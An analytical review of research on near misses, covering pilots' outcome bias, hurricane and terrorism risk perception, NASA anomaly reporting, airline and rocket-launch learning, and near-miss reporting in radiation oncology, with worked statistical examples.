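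In a test of hindsight bias, a second group of 62 pilots read about three planned flights and said how confident they were that each would end safely, in a turn back or in a crash. Ten days later they learned the outcomes and tried to recall their predictions. When a flight had ended safely or in a crash, they tended to remember having thought that outcome more likely than they had. Pilots could therefore learn even less from a lucky flight, since a pilot who believes she always expected to land safely sees nothing surprising to explain.

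Walmsley warns against applying the results to pilots in general, because the participants mostly flew smaller aircraft and had limited flight experience. A later study by Ana Martins and three colleagues recruited 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, reports that the pilots rated four decisions, each with a good or a bad ending. When the ending was good, they judged the decision more favourably and said they would be more likely to make it themselves. Both pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command and those with fewer showed the bias. But if each group had about 30 pilots, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' average ratings would be roughly half a standard deviation either way, so experience could still make a moderate difference.

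Some of the bad endings used by Martins and her colleagues look like near misses, although they did not set out to study these. In one, a flight with minimum fuel meets unexpected bad weather and has to break off its landing and go round. In another, a downdraft forces the crew into an emergency escape manoeuvre. In Dolan's description, neither flight crashes. Participants still rated the decisions with bad endings, as a group, lower than those with good ones. In Walmsley and Gilbey's study, by contrast, participants rated pilots who flew into cloud and got out much the same as pilots who never met cloud.

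The difference might come from the participants, since instrument-rated pilots may better understand how serious a missed landing on minimum fuel is. It might also come from the range of endings, because a narrow escape can look like a success next to a fatal crash but a failure next to a smooth landing. Neither study can show which explanation is right, but together they are evidence against the claim that people always treat near misses as successes.

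In his doctoral thesis, *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions* (2016), Walmsley found outcome bias in a study of 300 pilots. He then tried to reduce this and two other biases in three studies with 101 pilots by encouraging them to consider additional information and alternatives, but was largely unsuccessful. Discussing the research, The Psychologist suggests that raising awareness and adopting procedures that encourage slower, more deliberate reasoning may both be part of a solution. Walmsley's results are a reason to doubt that advice alone would help much.

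Walmsley and Gilbey's related 2016 journal article drew strong criticism. Perezgonzalez (2017), in *Open letter to The Independent*, objected to press coverage suggesting that practically all pilots were affected by cognitive biases, and argued that the results did not support many of the researchers' conclusions. Walmsley thanks a Jose Perezgonzalez as co-supervisor in the thesis, so the critic seems to have known the work well. *Alternative Facts in cognitive biases in visual pilots' weather-related decision making* (2017) attributes the problem to a blind reading of significance tests and raises the question of whether the article should be retracted.

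These criticisms concern the 2016 article, not the 2019 study of close calls, but the point about "practically all pilots" applies more widely. A significant difference between two averages does little to show how many people are biased. The Feldman group's gap was large, at 1.10 standard deviations, but if ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who read of a success would give a higher rating than a random person who read of a death only about 78% of the time.

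### Who has repeated the work

The original findings come from a small group of researchers. Tinsley and Dillon-Merrill (Robin Dillon) took up the same question in *'Whew that Was Close!'* (2012), a working paper whose first version dates from June 2005. In a more recent article, Tinsley thanks Dillon-Merrill, Peter Madsen and Jennifer Logg for making the underlying research possible, and names NASA and the National Science Foundation among its funders. The funding is a minor concern, since NASA gains little from a finding that its own staff misjudge near misses. A more serious limitation is that researchers who work together tend to reuse cases and measures, so a flaw in one can affect the whole series of studies.

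Some outside evidence, mainly from Walmsley and Gilbey, supports the claim that people judge a near miss much like a success. There is less outside evidence that near misses lead people to take more risk themselves. Kirshner's last two studies are relevant, as are the answers Martins's pilots gave about repeating a decision. But Martins had no group of pilots who read a decision without its ending, so the difference in their answers could again come from the bad endings alone.

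None of these researchers reran the rover simulation, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Dillon and Tinsley's circle has. The Feldman group's replication of Baron and Hershey's study would be a good model, and a sample as large as theirs would help settle how big the effect on choices is. To find out why the effect occurs, researchers would also have to vary the stated failure rate and ask about the odds in a way that participants cannot answer by repeating that rate.

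## How the description of a near miss changes the response

After their study of rover operators, Dillon and Tinsley joined Matthew Cronin of George Mason University to study how people decide to protect themselves and their homes. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports two experiments in which some participants learned of earlier storms that had done no harm. Those participants were less likely to buy flood insurance in the first experiment and less willing to evacuate before a hurricane in the second.

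### Harmless storms and the next one

The first experiment had about 100 participants, according to ASIS's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), a news item from an association of security professionals. They imagined they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. One group heard nothing about past storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and a third heard of near misses in the past three seasons.

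The press release on Newswise adds that people in the near-miss groups chose less insurance and sometimes none. It also says that the effect appeared among "professional risk experts" as well as the general public. The article's own abstract is more modest, and describes these participants as people with specific interests in risk and natural disasters. The experiment therefore shows that an interest in the subject does not protect people from the effect, but is weaker evidence about professional training. (The press release also says that participants had "experienced" a near miss, when they had only been told of one.)

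If the 100 participants were split evenly, each group had about 33 people. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages near 50% is about 24 points either way. The experiment can therefore reliably detect only a large effect, and it cannot measure the size of that effect precisely.

Dillon and colleagues call the drop in perceived risk normatively inappropriate, meaning that people ought not to feel safer on this evidence. Whether they are right depends on what a buyer believed beforehand. Suppose she puts the chance of a hurricane in any season at 20% and the chance that it would flood the house at 50%, which makes the risk of a flood 10% a year. Both figures are rough guesses, Beta(1, 4) and Beta(1, 1) in the notation used earlier. If each of the next three seasons brings one harmless hurricane, her estimates become 50% and 20%. The risk of a flood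 is still 10%, so she has as much reason to buy insurance as before.

A buyer with long weather records, like the managers with a long record of faults, could reasonably relax and buy less insurance. Three escapes would leave her estimate of storm frequency at 20%, so the risk would fall to 4%. A lower rate of insurance in the near-miss groups therefore does not by itself show that people reasoned badly.

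The second experiment is more informative because the researchers varied the statistical probability that the hurricane would do damage. They still reported that near-miss information strongly affected decisions to evacuate. Participants who knew the odds had less to learn from earlier storms, so updating is a less likely explanation here than in the insurance experiment.

Varying the odds is also the way to distinguish a feeling of safety from base-rate neglect, but a strong average effect is not enough to tell them apart, as these invented evacuation rates show.

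| What people heard and how they used it | Low stated odds of damage | High stated odds of damage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No near miss | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| A near miss: they feel safer but still use the odds | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| A near miss: they mostly neglect the odds | 35% | 45% | 40% |

In each of the two lower rows, near-miss information reduces evacuation by an average of 20 points, but raising the odds increases it by 40 points in one row and only 10 in the other.

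Evidence from real evacuations gives less support to the near-miss effect. Dillon describes a 1998 study in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter examined how people in South Carolina responded to two hurricanes in 1996. Some had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no evidence that this had produced a "cry wolf" effect by the time Hurricane Fran approached, and concluded that the premature evacuations played only a minor role in decisions about Fran.

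The cry-wolf effect makes people trust warnings less, while the near-miss effect makes them fear the storm less. Either should have kept more people at home. The result may have differed because Bertha went elsewhere, so residents did not see their own houses withstand it and it gave them little reason to think those houses were strong. People facing a real hurricane can also consult forecasts, official advice and neighbours, any of which could outweigh the memory of the last storm. A written scenario leaves most of these out, so it may make the near miss seem more important than it would be in real life.

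### Disasters that did not occur and disasters that almost happened

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab failed to detonate a bomb hidden in his underwear on Flight 253 to Detroit, and passengers had time to subdue him. ASIS lists this among the researchers' examples of a near miss. It is accurate to say that alert passengers stopped an attack, and also that everyone on board survived because the bomb was faulty. Dillon says every near miss has "some plasticity in interpretation" and can serve as evidence that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant.

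Tinsley and colleagues' 2012 experiments tested whether people's interpretation of a near miss affects what they do next. People can see a near miss as a disaster that "did not occur" (the resilient kind defined earlier) or as one that "almost happened" (the vulnerable kind). When people saw a near miss as resilient, they underestimated the danger of later hazards and made riskier decisions, such as taking no steps to protect themselves. Seeing it as vulnerable countered the near-miss effect and encouraged people to take protective steps.

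The researchers found this pattern in three settings: households deciding whether to evacuate for a hurricane, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. The first two both involve hurricanes, but householders already live in the storm's path, whereas cruise passengers choose to sail into it. In drilling, the danger comes from the operation itself. The participants also differed in how much expertise they had with the hazards. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to home ownership or to people who know nothing about the danger.

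The claim that the vulnerable description encourages protection is easy to misread, because the size of the benefit depends on the comparison group. Suppose 60% of people evacuate after hearing of no near miss, and 40% after hearing of a resilient one. If 60% evacuate after hearing of a vulnerable one, the description has only cancelled the near-miss effect. If 75% do, the near miss has made people more cautious than they would have been without it. A writer could say that the vulnerable description "reverses" the effect in either case.

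The findings fit the more modest claim. In this line of research, people who heard of a vulnerable near miss were about as likely to take precautions as people who heard of none. When Dillon writes that vulnerable information makes people more likely to protect themselves, she is comparing them with people who had resilient information, not with people who had no information. She also describes the mention of possible harm as something that "counteracts" the resilient effect, which suggests two influences pulling in opposite directions. Readers learn that everyone was fine, which reassures them, and that someone nearly was not, which alarms them. (A small rise above the control group could still exist, since "about as likely" covers differences too small for the experiments to detect.)

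A description may only need to return people to their original level of caution. Three harmless hurricanes left the first home buyer's estimate at exactly 10%, so she should act as if she had never heard of them. If she had heard of only one, her estimate would have risen to 11%. A description that made her much more cautious than these estimates justify would lead her to take too many precautions instead of too few.

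These results also affect whether a near miss is worth mentioning. An official who wants people to evacuate gains little by telling them about a close call they had not heard of, and an account that reads like a success story could make them less cautious than if they had heard nothing. After a storm, though, most people in the area know they came through unharmed, and many will have begun to feel safer. Describing how close the storm came to killing someone could then undo some of that reassurance.

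### Why the description makes a difference

Risk depends on how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. Dillon believes that near misses mainly change people's view of how bad it would be. People remember that the last storm did no harm, so they expect less harm from the next one than they otherwise would, but they don't change their view of how likely a storm is.

Suppose a householder thinks a flood has a 10% chance of happening and would cost her $100,000. Her expected loss is $10,000, so protection is worth buying at $6,000. After a harmless storm, she would still tell a researcher that the chance of a flood is 10%, but she now imagines a wet carpet and some ruined furniture, at a cost of $40,000. Her expected loss falls to $4,000, so she turns down the protection.

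This would explain why people in Dillon and Tinsley's rover study took more risk without necessarily revising the probability of failure. It would also explain why repeating the odds to the householder might not help, since she already accepts them. Even if she exaggerated them to 14%, her expected loss would still be only $5,600.

Dillon presents this mechanism as a belief, and the researchers have not always described the effect this way. In the 2011 press release on Newswise, she says people may acknowledge the role of chance yet come to see the good outcome as "more of a sure thing". That sounds like a change in how likely people think harm is, rather than in how bad they think it would be.

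The two descriptions are easier to reconcile once we know which event the likelihood refers to. Suppose researchers ask people how likely a hurricane is and how bad one would be. Someone whose house has survived three hurricanes can sensibly expect less damage, because she has learned something about how well the house withstands them. If the questions are about a flood instead, her escapes are no evidence of how bad one would be, since none of the hurricanes flooded the house. A fall in perceived consequences is therefore a clear mistake only when people are judging the harm itself rather than the event that might cause it.

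#### Optimism

Dillon and Tinsley later looked for a different explanation in two more experiments about a hurricane threat. In the first, some participants had no information about an earlier near miss, some heard of one with no negative consequences, and others heard of one with prominent negative details. Those who heard of the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than participants in either other group.

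The researchers also examined participants' general optimism and their risk propensity, or general willingness to take risks. Risk propensity was much the same in all three groups, so the near miss does not seem to have made people more willing to take risks in general. But people who had heard of an escape without obvious signs of damage were more optimistic, and Dillon and Tinsley concluded that optimism mediated the effect on their decisions.

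Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third. To measure it, researchers estimate how much the near miss raises optimism and how much optimism lowers the chance of taking precautions among people who heard the same story, then multiply the two. If a harmless near miss raised optimism by 2 points, and each point cut the chance of evacuating by 3 percentage points, optimism would account for a drop of 6 percentage points. If the total drop were 15 percentage points, the other 9 would need a different explanation.

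The first of these links is well supported, because the evidence comes from comparing groups that heard different stories. The second is a correlation, and optimistic people may be less likely to evacuate for some other reason, such as picturing a sturdier house when they read the scenario. To rule this out, researchers would have to change people's optimism by some means unrelated to storms and see whether their decisions changed too.

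The change in general optimism is also surprising. Psychologists usually treat optimism as a fairly stable part of personality, and reading about one storm should not affect it much. Perhaps the story put people in a better mood, so they answered the questions more optimistically.

Optimism and perceived consequences could both be part of the explanation, since an optimist may well imagine a milder flood. But optimism should affect a wider range of decisions. If a harmless hurricane makes people more optimistic in general, they should also become a little more careless about burglary or icy roads. If it only makes hurricanes seem less destructive, their other decisions should stay the same.

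#### Messages about the risk

In the second of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether messages about the hazard's risk could offset the influence of near misses. The content such a message needs depends on which explanation is right. If people have come to imagine a milder disaster, the message should describe the damage. Dillon gives similar advice in *Close encounters*, writing that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act, and that those who have had a resilient near miss may need more information about possible harm.

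Describing the damage a flood could do might not persuade an optimist, because she can agree that it would be terrible and still expect to be spared. She might respond better to evidence that she is at risk too, such as a list of streets like hers that flooded in the last storm.

In the Newswise release, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin also suggest that people may need to be "explicitly taught to counteract their gut feelings". Walmsley's attempts to reduce bias among pilots largely failed, which is a reason to expect little from such teaching. Changing how an event is described looks more promising, since wording did alter participants' decisions in the experiments.

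### How readers differ and how alarm fades

In an experiment on wording, researchers choose which description each person reads, but outside the laboratory people usually have to interpret an event themselves. In *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) studied how people come to see an event as resilient or vulnerable, and how this affects their sense of risk and their preparations. Evidence of this kind needs more careful interpretation because a cautious person may be more inclined both to see a storm as a close call and to stock up on sandbags. Her caution, rather than her view of the storm, could then explain why she bought them.

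People can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the public concluded that nuclear power was dangerous. Industry spokespeople concluded that it was safe, pointing out that very little radiation had escaped and that nobody had died.

Some of the disagreement may come from lasting differences between people. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal as a Psychological Trait* presents the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, a questionnaire that measures a person's tendency to see near misses as vulnerable or resilient. The researchers wrote 21 items, tested them on 298 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and kept 10 of the items.

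Item response theory is a way to decide which questions are worth keeping. It relates a person's answer on each item to their position on the trait that the questionnaire is meant to measure. "Polytomous" means that an item has more than two possible answers, such as a range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In a common version of the model, the chance that someone gives a particular answer or a stronger one is

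1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's position on the trait, b is the position at which the chance is 50%, and a is how sharply the item separates people on either side of b. For someone one unit above b, the chance is 88% if a is 2, but only 62% if a is 0.5. The second item is not much better than a coin toss at telling such a person from someone at b, so it is a good candidate for removal.

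The researchers compared scores on the scale with measures of risk-taking and locus of control (how far people believe they control what happens to them) to check that the scale measured something different from both. They also found that scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. They conclude that the response depends on the person as well as the event.

This is an important qualification to the research on wording, because a description that emphasizes vulnerability might raise caution on average but have little effect on people strongly inclined to see escapes as successes. Those may be the people officials most want to reach. It is less certain that the tendency is a lasting trait. Researchers would have to show that people who score high one year also tend to score high the next. The prediction would also be less impressive if the scenario resembled the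 questionnaire items, because people who answer similar questions similarly may not behave the same way before a real storm.

Other people also influence how someone interprets a near miss. Dillon notes that whether people protect themselves depends partly on what their neighbours decide to do. She says researchers should next study which interpretation would prevail in a group where some members had lived through resilient near misses and others through vulnerable ones. A natural place to study this would be a street where one house lost its roof and nine were undamaged, since the owner who lost a roof would have the most vivid story but nine others could describe escaping damage.

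Even when a near miss alarms people at first, the alarm fades. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments on failed attacks. As time passed, people saw less risk of similar attacks, partly because they came to think the failed attempt had been less close to succeeding.

Some loss of concern is reasonable, because months without another attempted attack are evidence that attempts are rare. But they are not evidence about how close the last one came to succeeding. If a bomb failed because of a damp fuse, people who think a year later that it was further from going off than they first believed are misjudging what happened, unless investigators have found something new in the meantime.

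Kirshner's theory of abstract and concrete thinking implies that a recent escape should reassure people more than an old one, but in these studies a recent failed attack worried them more. The theory and this finding are compatible if most people see a failed attack as a sign of vulnerability from the start. Recency might then strengthen whichever interpretation people already have, so a harmless storm would be more comforting if it were recent, and a failed bombing more frightening.

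Concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly than concern about a specific kind of attack, and further attempts revived it. Without reference points, such as earlier attacks they knew of, people found it hard to judge either the risk or how close an attack had come to succeeding. An account of a failed attack may therefore sound like a warning to someone who remembers a similar bomb that exploded, but mean little to someone who doesn't.

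### One storm described in two ways

Suppose a storm crosses a small town on a Saturday night. In Mill Lane, a poplar falls in the garden of Ruth Adeyemi, a retired teacher. It breaks a bench and comes to rest a metre from the wall of the bedroom where she is asleep. The local newspaper could report it like this:

> Saturday's storm passed over Mill Lane without injuries. One tree came down, but no houses were damaged, and power was back by breakfast.

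It could also report it like this:

> A poplar fell in Ruth Adeyemi's garden on Saturday night while she slept. It smashed a bench and stopped one metre from her bedroom wall. An hour earlier, the wind had been blowing towards the house.

Both reports are true, but the first describes a disaster that did not occur, while the second describes one that almost happened. Three details account for most of the difference.

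The broken bench is the detail with the best experimental support. In Dillon and Tinsley's later hurricane experiment, a near miss without signs of damage made people less cautious, but one with prominent negative details did not. Dillon likewise writes that harm creates associations with vulnerability. The bench is worth very little, but it shows what the trunk does to things it lands on. The only mention of damage in the first report is that the houses had none.

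The word "almost" fits because the change in the wind shows readers how little would have had to be different for the tree to hit the house. The research on failed attacks indirectly supports including a detail like this. People's sense of how close an attack came partly explained how much risk they saw afterwards, but the research concerned bombs and the passage of time, not the wording of a report on a storm.

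Dillon's account of the mechanism makes it reasonable to name Adeyemi. If a near miss reassures people by making the consequences seem milder, then identifying the woman who was asleep behind the wall should make them seem serious again. To find out how much the name contributes, a researcher could write eight versions of the report, one for each combination of the three details being present or absent, and ask readers of each whether they would have their own trees inspected.

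The detail about the wind is also the easiest to abuse, because a writer can nearly always find some small change that would have made a harmless event fatal. Suppose the storm lasted six hours and the tree was equally likely to fall at any moment. The chance of it falling on Adeyemi was about 50% if the wind blew towards the house for three hours, but about 1.4% if it blew that way for only five minutes. The sentence in the second report would be true in both cases, so the newspaper should also print how long the wind blew towards the house.

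## What organisational records and field studies show

Participants in the experiments responded to events on paper, where a bad choice had little consequence for them. Researchers have also studied organisations' records and asked staff about their own work to learn how people treat near misses when a spacecraft, an aircraft or a patient is at stake. Most of this research is about whether organisations notice near misses and improve after them. Hardly any of it measures whether people take more risk after a lucky escape, which is the proposed near-miss effect.

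### Anomaly reports from unmanned spacecraft

Dillon and Tinsley studied NASA's files with Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University (BYU), and Edward Rogers, chief knowledge officer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* draws on a database of anomaly reports from unmanned missions. Engineers file these reports when something on a spacecraft does not behave as it should. The reports cover 1989 to 2010, according to the BYU News article *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014).

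The researchers found that the rate of near-miss reports rose with both safety climate and the stakes of the project, and that the two interacted. Safety climate is staff's shared sense of how much their leaders value safety against other goals. BYU News describes it as how strongly NASA's leaders stressed safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and describes the stakes as the emphasis on the project's significance.

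Suppose a minor mission in a poor climate produces 4 near-miss reports a year, and either a better climate or higher stakes would raise this to 6. If the two effects added up, a major mission in a good climate would produce 8. If each effect also strengthened the other, it might produce 10.

This fits the laboratory finding that people tend to count near misses as successes. If engineers judged anomalies only by their technical seriousness, their reporting would not depend on what their leaders were stressing that year. According to BYU News, the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, launched during a period of low near-miss reporting.

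The pattern in the records has other possible explanations, though. Important missions tend to have more equipment that can fail and more people watching it. Leaders may also stress safety after a run of trouble, when there is more to report. In the laboratory follow-ups, experimenters could show everyone the same event and change only the setting. Climate and stakes each made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. The experiments therefore make the cause reasonably clear, but how much of the pattern in the records it explains is unknown.

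An audit from the middle of the period gives a less flattering view of NASA's safety climate. NASA's Administrator declared safety the agency's highest priority in April 1998, but *Safety Considerations at Goddard Space Flight Center* (1999), by NASA's Office of Inspector General, found that staff at Goddard were not reporting close calls. The auditors blamed the lack of a clear reporting policy, poor control over the filing of reports and some managers' lack of commitment to safety. These close calls were workplace mishaps, such as an accident that could have injured someone, not anomalies in flight. Still, the audit suggests that a leader's announcements are a poor measure of safety climate. Madsen likewise told BYU News that "it takes not just talking about it, but backing it up".

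### Messages about safety and significance

Organisations can change their messages much more easily than their climate. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Both the students and the NASA participants examined near misses more critically after subtle prompts meant to make them feel accountable, see the project as significant or be more averse to risk.

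Such prompts are a form of priming, so the doubts about Kirshner's second study apply here too. But a line about what the organisation values resembles what staff might read in a real memo more than most priming tasks do. Participants may also guess from it which answer the researchers want. That would be a flaw in a test of how people perceive luck, but a smaller one in a test of messages, because employees also try to work out what their managers want to hear.

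A message can make people more critical without making them better at recognising near misses. Suppose participants rate a manager 6 out of 7 after both a success and a near miss. If a message lowers both ratings to 5, participants have become harsher but no more alert to luck. If it lowers only the near-miss rating, to 4, they are separating the two. The follow-up experiments in *Organizational Correctives* are stronger evidence on this point because they concerned people's ability to make that distinction.

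If people who read a "safety-first" version of the spacecraft case are more critical than people who read a "risk-tolerant" version, the first message may have made readers more critical, or the second may have made them less so. Adding a third version with no message would show which. An organisation that already talks constantly about boldness might gain more from stopping than from adding a slogan about safety.

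### Which near misses airlines learn from

Noticing a near miss is of little use unless somebody then changes something. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, looked for signs of such changes at American airlines between 1990 and 2007. They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method suited to counts of rare events. In a simplified version, the number of accidents to expect from an airline in a given period is

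e^(a + bN)

where N is the number of near misses of some kind that the airline has already had, a is the airline's own baseline, and b is the change that goes with each near miss. If b were −0.02, ten more near misses would go with about 18% fewer accidents afterwards. Because every airline has its own baseline, the method compares an airline's better periods with its worse ones, and not a large carrier with a small one.

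Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warnings of significant danger. Madsen's explanation, given in the Georgetown McDonough School of Business release *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, is that airlines learn when an event fits a recognised category that people know has caused accidents before.

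Claims Journal, in *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), gives fire on board and ice on the wings as examples of events that airlines attend to, and an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should be stationary as one that they do not. The Daily Universe, in *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* (2016), lists more of the apparently harmless kind: a crew member who becomes incapacitated, faults in cockpit displays, poor handling while the aircraft slows after landing, congestion on taxiways, and nuisance warnings and false alarms. (The newspaper wrongly presents these as the study's whole definition of a near miss.)

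The last items on that list are a problem for the study. A false alarm involves no danger, so an airline might have been right to do nothing after one. If the harmless-looking category contains many such events, part of the missing improvement is to be expected.

Airlines may also have learned in ways the regression could not detect. Suppose a rise in taxiway incidents means that the danger of an accident has grown by 10%, and the airline's response then cuts it by 10%. The number of accidents barely changes, and b is near zero even though the airline learned. For obvious dangers, the response was apparently strong enough to outweigh any such growth.

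The improvement after an airline's own accidents may also be due to chance. An airline with three accidents in one year would probably have had fewer the next year even if it had changed nothing. Obvious near misses might show the same pattern if they cluster in the same bad years. But this kind of chance doesn't explain why airlines improved after *other* airlines' accidents, so at least some of the learning looks real.

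An airline that fails to improve after a near miss has not necessarily started taking more risk. The airline study supports the view that organisations fail to learn from harmless near misses, which is a weaker claim than that near misses lead them to take more risk.

Airlines could not investigate everything. In a press release quoted by The Daily Universe, Madsen cites studies that found at least one potentially hazardous crew error on 68% of commercial flights. Choosing events that resemble past accidents is sensible, since those categories have proved deadly, but it leaves out dangers that have not yet killed anyone. According to Claims Journal, Madsen suggests looking at events that the industry once considered unacceptable and that now happen often. Airlines can do this without knowing in advance which events will matter.

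### Failed and successful rocket launches

Rockets fail much more often than airliners crash, so researchers can compare what organisations learn from failure and from success. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, makes this comparison. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, the study covered more than 4,600 orbital launches across nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 (about 9%) failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than organisations with none on record.

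Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly the benefit of each kind of experience faded. After a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had gained from failures and 34% of what they had gained from successes. If those rates held, the benefit of a failure would halve in about six years and that of a success in under eight months. These figures are based on how much weight an old launch still deserved in a prediction of the next one. The researchers did not test what engineers remembered.

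Launch programmes that fail repeatedly are more likely to lose their funding. Suppose ten programmes each have an early failure, and governments cancel the five worst. The other five will have a better record from then on, even if nobody in them learned anything. Researchers studying launches have to rule this out before crediting the whole improvement to learning.

Near misses are hard to see in launch data of this kind. Launch failures are high-profile and hard to conceal, as the University of Colorado Denver notes in *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), so the count of failures is probably sound. But a rocket that reached orbit by luck is recorded as a success, just like one that flew perfectly. Stephanie Barr, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, points out that a programme with several near misses can therefore look more reliable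 than a consistently healthy one with a single unusual failure.

According to strategy+business, the research also shows that organisations are poor at finding new knowledge in near misses and small failures. The weak learning from successes is consistent with this, but it could also mean that organisations learned a good deal from near misses and nothing from the far more numerous clean flights. To find out, a researcher would have to use the engineering reports to separate the successes into near misses and clean flights.

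### Pilots who answer to a supervisor

Michael Morris and Paul Moore studied how individual pilots, rather than organisations, learn from close calls. A pilot who has narrowly missed another aircraft might think "that could have killed me" or "if I had looked left before turning, it would not have happened". Psychologists call the second thought an upward counterfactual, because the pilot imagines a better course of events, and a self-focused one, because she imagines changing her own action.

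Morris and Moore (2000), in *The Lessons We (Don't) Learn*, predicted that pilots learn from a close call when they think about what they could have done better, and that pilots who answer to supervisors have fewer of these thoughts. Accounts that experienced pilots had filed with NASA after dangerous incidents supported both predictions. Some doubt remains because a pilot with a supervisor may have blamed herself privately but left this out of her report. Pilots who answer to an organisation may also differ from other pilots in their training and the aircraft they fly.

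To control for such differences, Morris and Moore randomly assigned students in a flight simulator to different conditions of accountability. The results agreed with the findings from real incidents. The students were novices with no licence to lose, but this agreement makes the research some of the better evidence on learning from near misses.

It also adds to the research on wording. A pilot who thinks "a disaster almost happened" is imagining a worse ending. That may convince her that the danger was real, but she doesn't learn what to do next time from it, as she does from the thought about looking left.

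The finding seems to conflict with the studies of organisational messages, in which a sense of accountability made people *more* critical of near misses, but both can be right. Morris and Moore's pilots were considering their own mistakes, and admitting one to a supervisor could harm them. Someone assessing another person's project has less to fear from criticising it, and accountability may make them look harder. If so, telling staff that they will answer for their decisions could make them review other teams' work more critically and describe their own more defensively. None of these studies compared the two situations directly, so this explanation is a guess.

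*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a European study of 2,208 voluntary reports by commercial pilots, found that how often pilots reported depended on the type of failure. Opportunities to learn were especially lacking for incidents that came from poor decisions, which fits the idea that mistakes of judgment are the hardest to learn from. The study also found that confidential reporting helped.

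### Pacemakers and willingness to report

In *Psychological safety and near miss events in radiation oncology*, Kundu, Jung and colleagues surveyed the radiation oncology department of a Los Angeles hospital, and 95 of 127 staff responded. The survey described a patient with a pacemaker who needed cardiac clearance before treatment. For each of six versions of events, staff said how likely others would be to report it and how successful it was.

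| What happened | Likelihood of a report (1 to 7) | Success (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check, and the patient has no pacemaker | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| A systematic check finds the pacemaker | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| No check, but the patient happens to have no pacemaker | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Someone finds the pacemaker incidentally | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| A patient with a pacemaker has the treatment without ill effects | 6.1 | 1.6 |
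| A patient with a pacemaker has the treatment and develops an irregular heartbeat | 6.5 | 1.2 |

In the spacecraft study, a near miss received about the same rating as a success. Here, however, the patient who escaped harm by luck scored 1.6, much closer to the 1.2 for the patient who was harmed than to the 6.3 for an ordinary treatment.

Several things could explain this. Staff saw all the versions together, which makes the missing check stand out. They had a clear rule to compare events with, whereas the spacecraft manager faced a series of debatable decisions. They were also rating the event rather than a person. Whatever the reason, not everyone counts near misses as successes, and professionals with a definite standard may largely avoid doing so.

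Closeness to harm still affected reporting. Missing the check is the same mistake whether or not the patient has a pacemaker, yet the likelihood of a report was 6.1 when the patient had one and 4.6 when the patient did not. (By Sandman's reasoning about infection control, the patient without a pacemaker was never in danger, although nobody knew that at the time.) If 2% of patients have pacemakers and staff miss the check equally often for everyone, there will be 49 missed checks on patients without pacemakers for every one on a patient with a pacemaker. Nearly all the evidence about how often staff miss the check would then be in the events they are less willing to report.

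Kundu, Jung and Valle (2021) used similar pacemaker cases in *Missing the near miss* and also concluded that staff's willingness to report an event depends on how they perceive it.

#### Whether people feel safe to speak

The department's researchers were also interested in psychological safety, the belief that one can take a social risk, such as admitting a mistake, without suffering for it. *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes a related survey of 78 radiation oncology staff by a group that included Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School. Staff with more psychological safety were more willing to report events that "nearly happened". The researchers called this effect "huge", but almost negligible for events that "could have happened".

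That contrast is probably too strong. The odds ratio for events that almost happened was 1.60, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.37. A ratio of 1.60 would raise a 50% chance of reporting to about 62%. In the survey of 95 staff, the regression coefficient was 0.47 for the treatment that did no harm and 0.36 for the one where the patient had no pacemaker. Two estimates of similar size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. The 78 respondents were 61.4% of those surveyed, which again implies a department of 127, so the two surveys probably drew on the same people and should not count as independent confirmation.

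*Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems* (2023) links survey answers from a department of the same size to the reports that staff filed in 2018. Senior physicians felt safest, with an average score of 5.68 out of 7, but filed the fewest reports. Therapists felt least safe, at 3.56, and filed an average of 1.35 reports each. Physicists and dosimetrists, who plan the doses, also scored low and filed an average of 1.78 each.

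In interviews, physicians said they preferred to raise problems in person, while others valued a form that spared them the conversation. One nurse said that staff used the system "when we feel like our needs and frustrations aren't getting heard". The work itself may also matter, since a physicist who checks treatment plans all day will come across more errors than most physicians do. The researchers also had to leave out 74 of the 203 reports because they were anonymous, and people who feel unsafe have the most reason to report anonymously.

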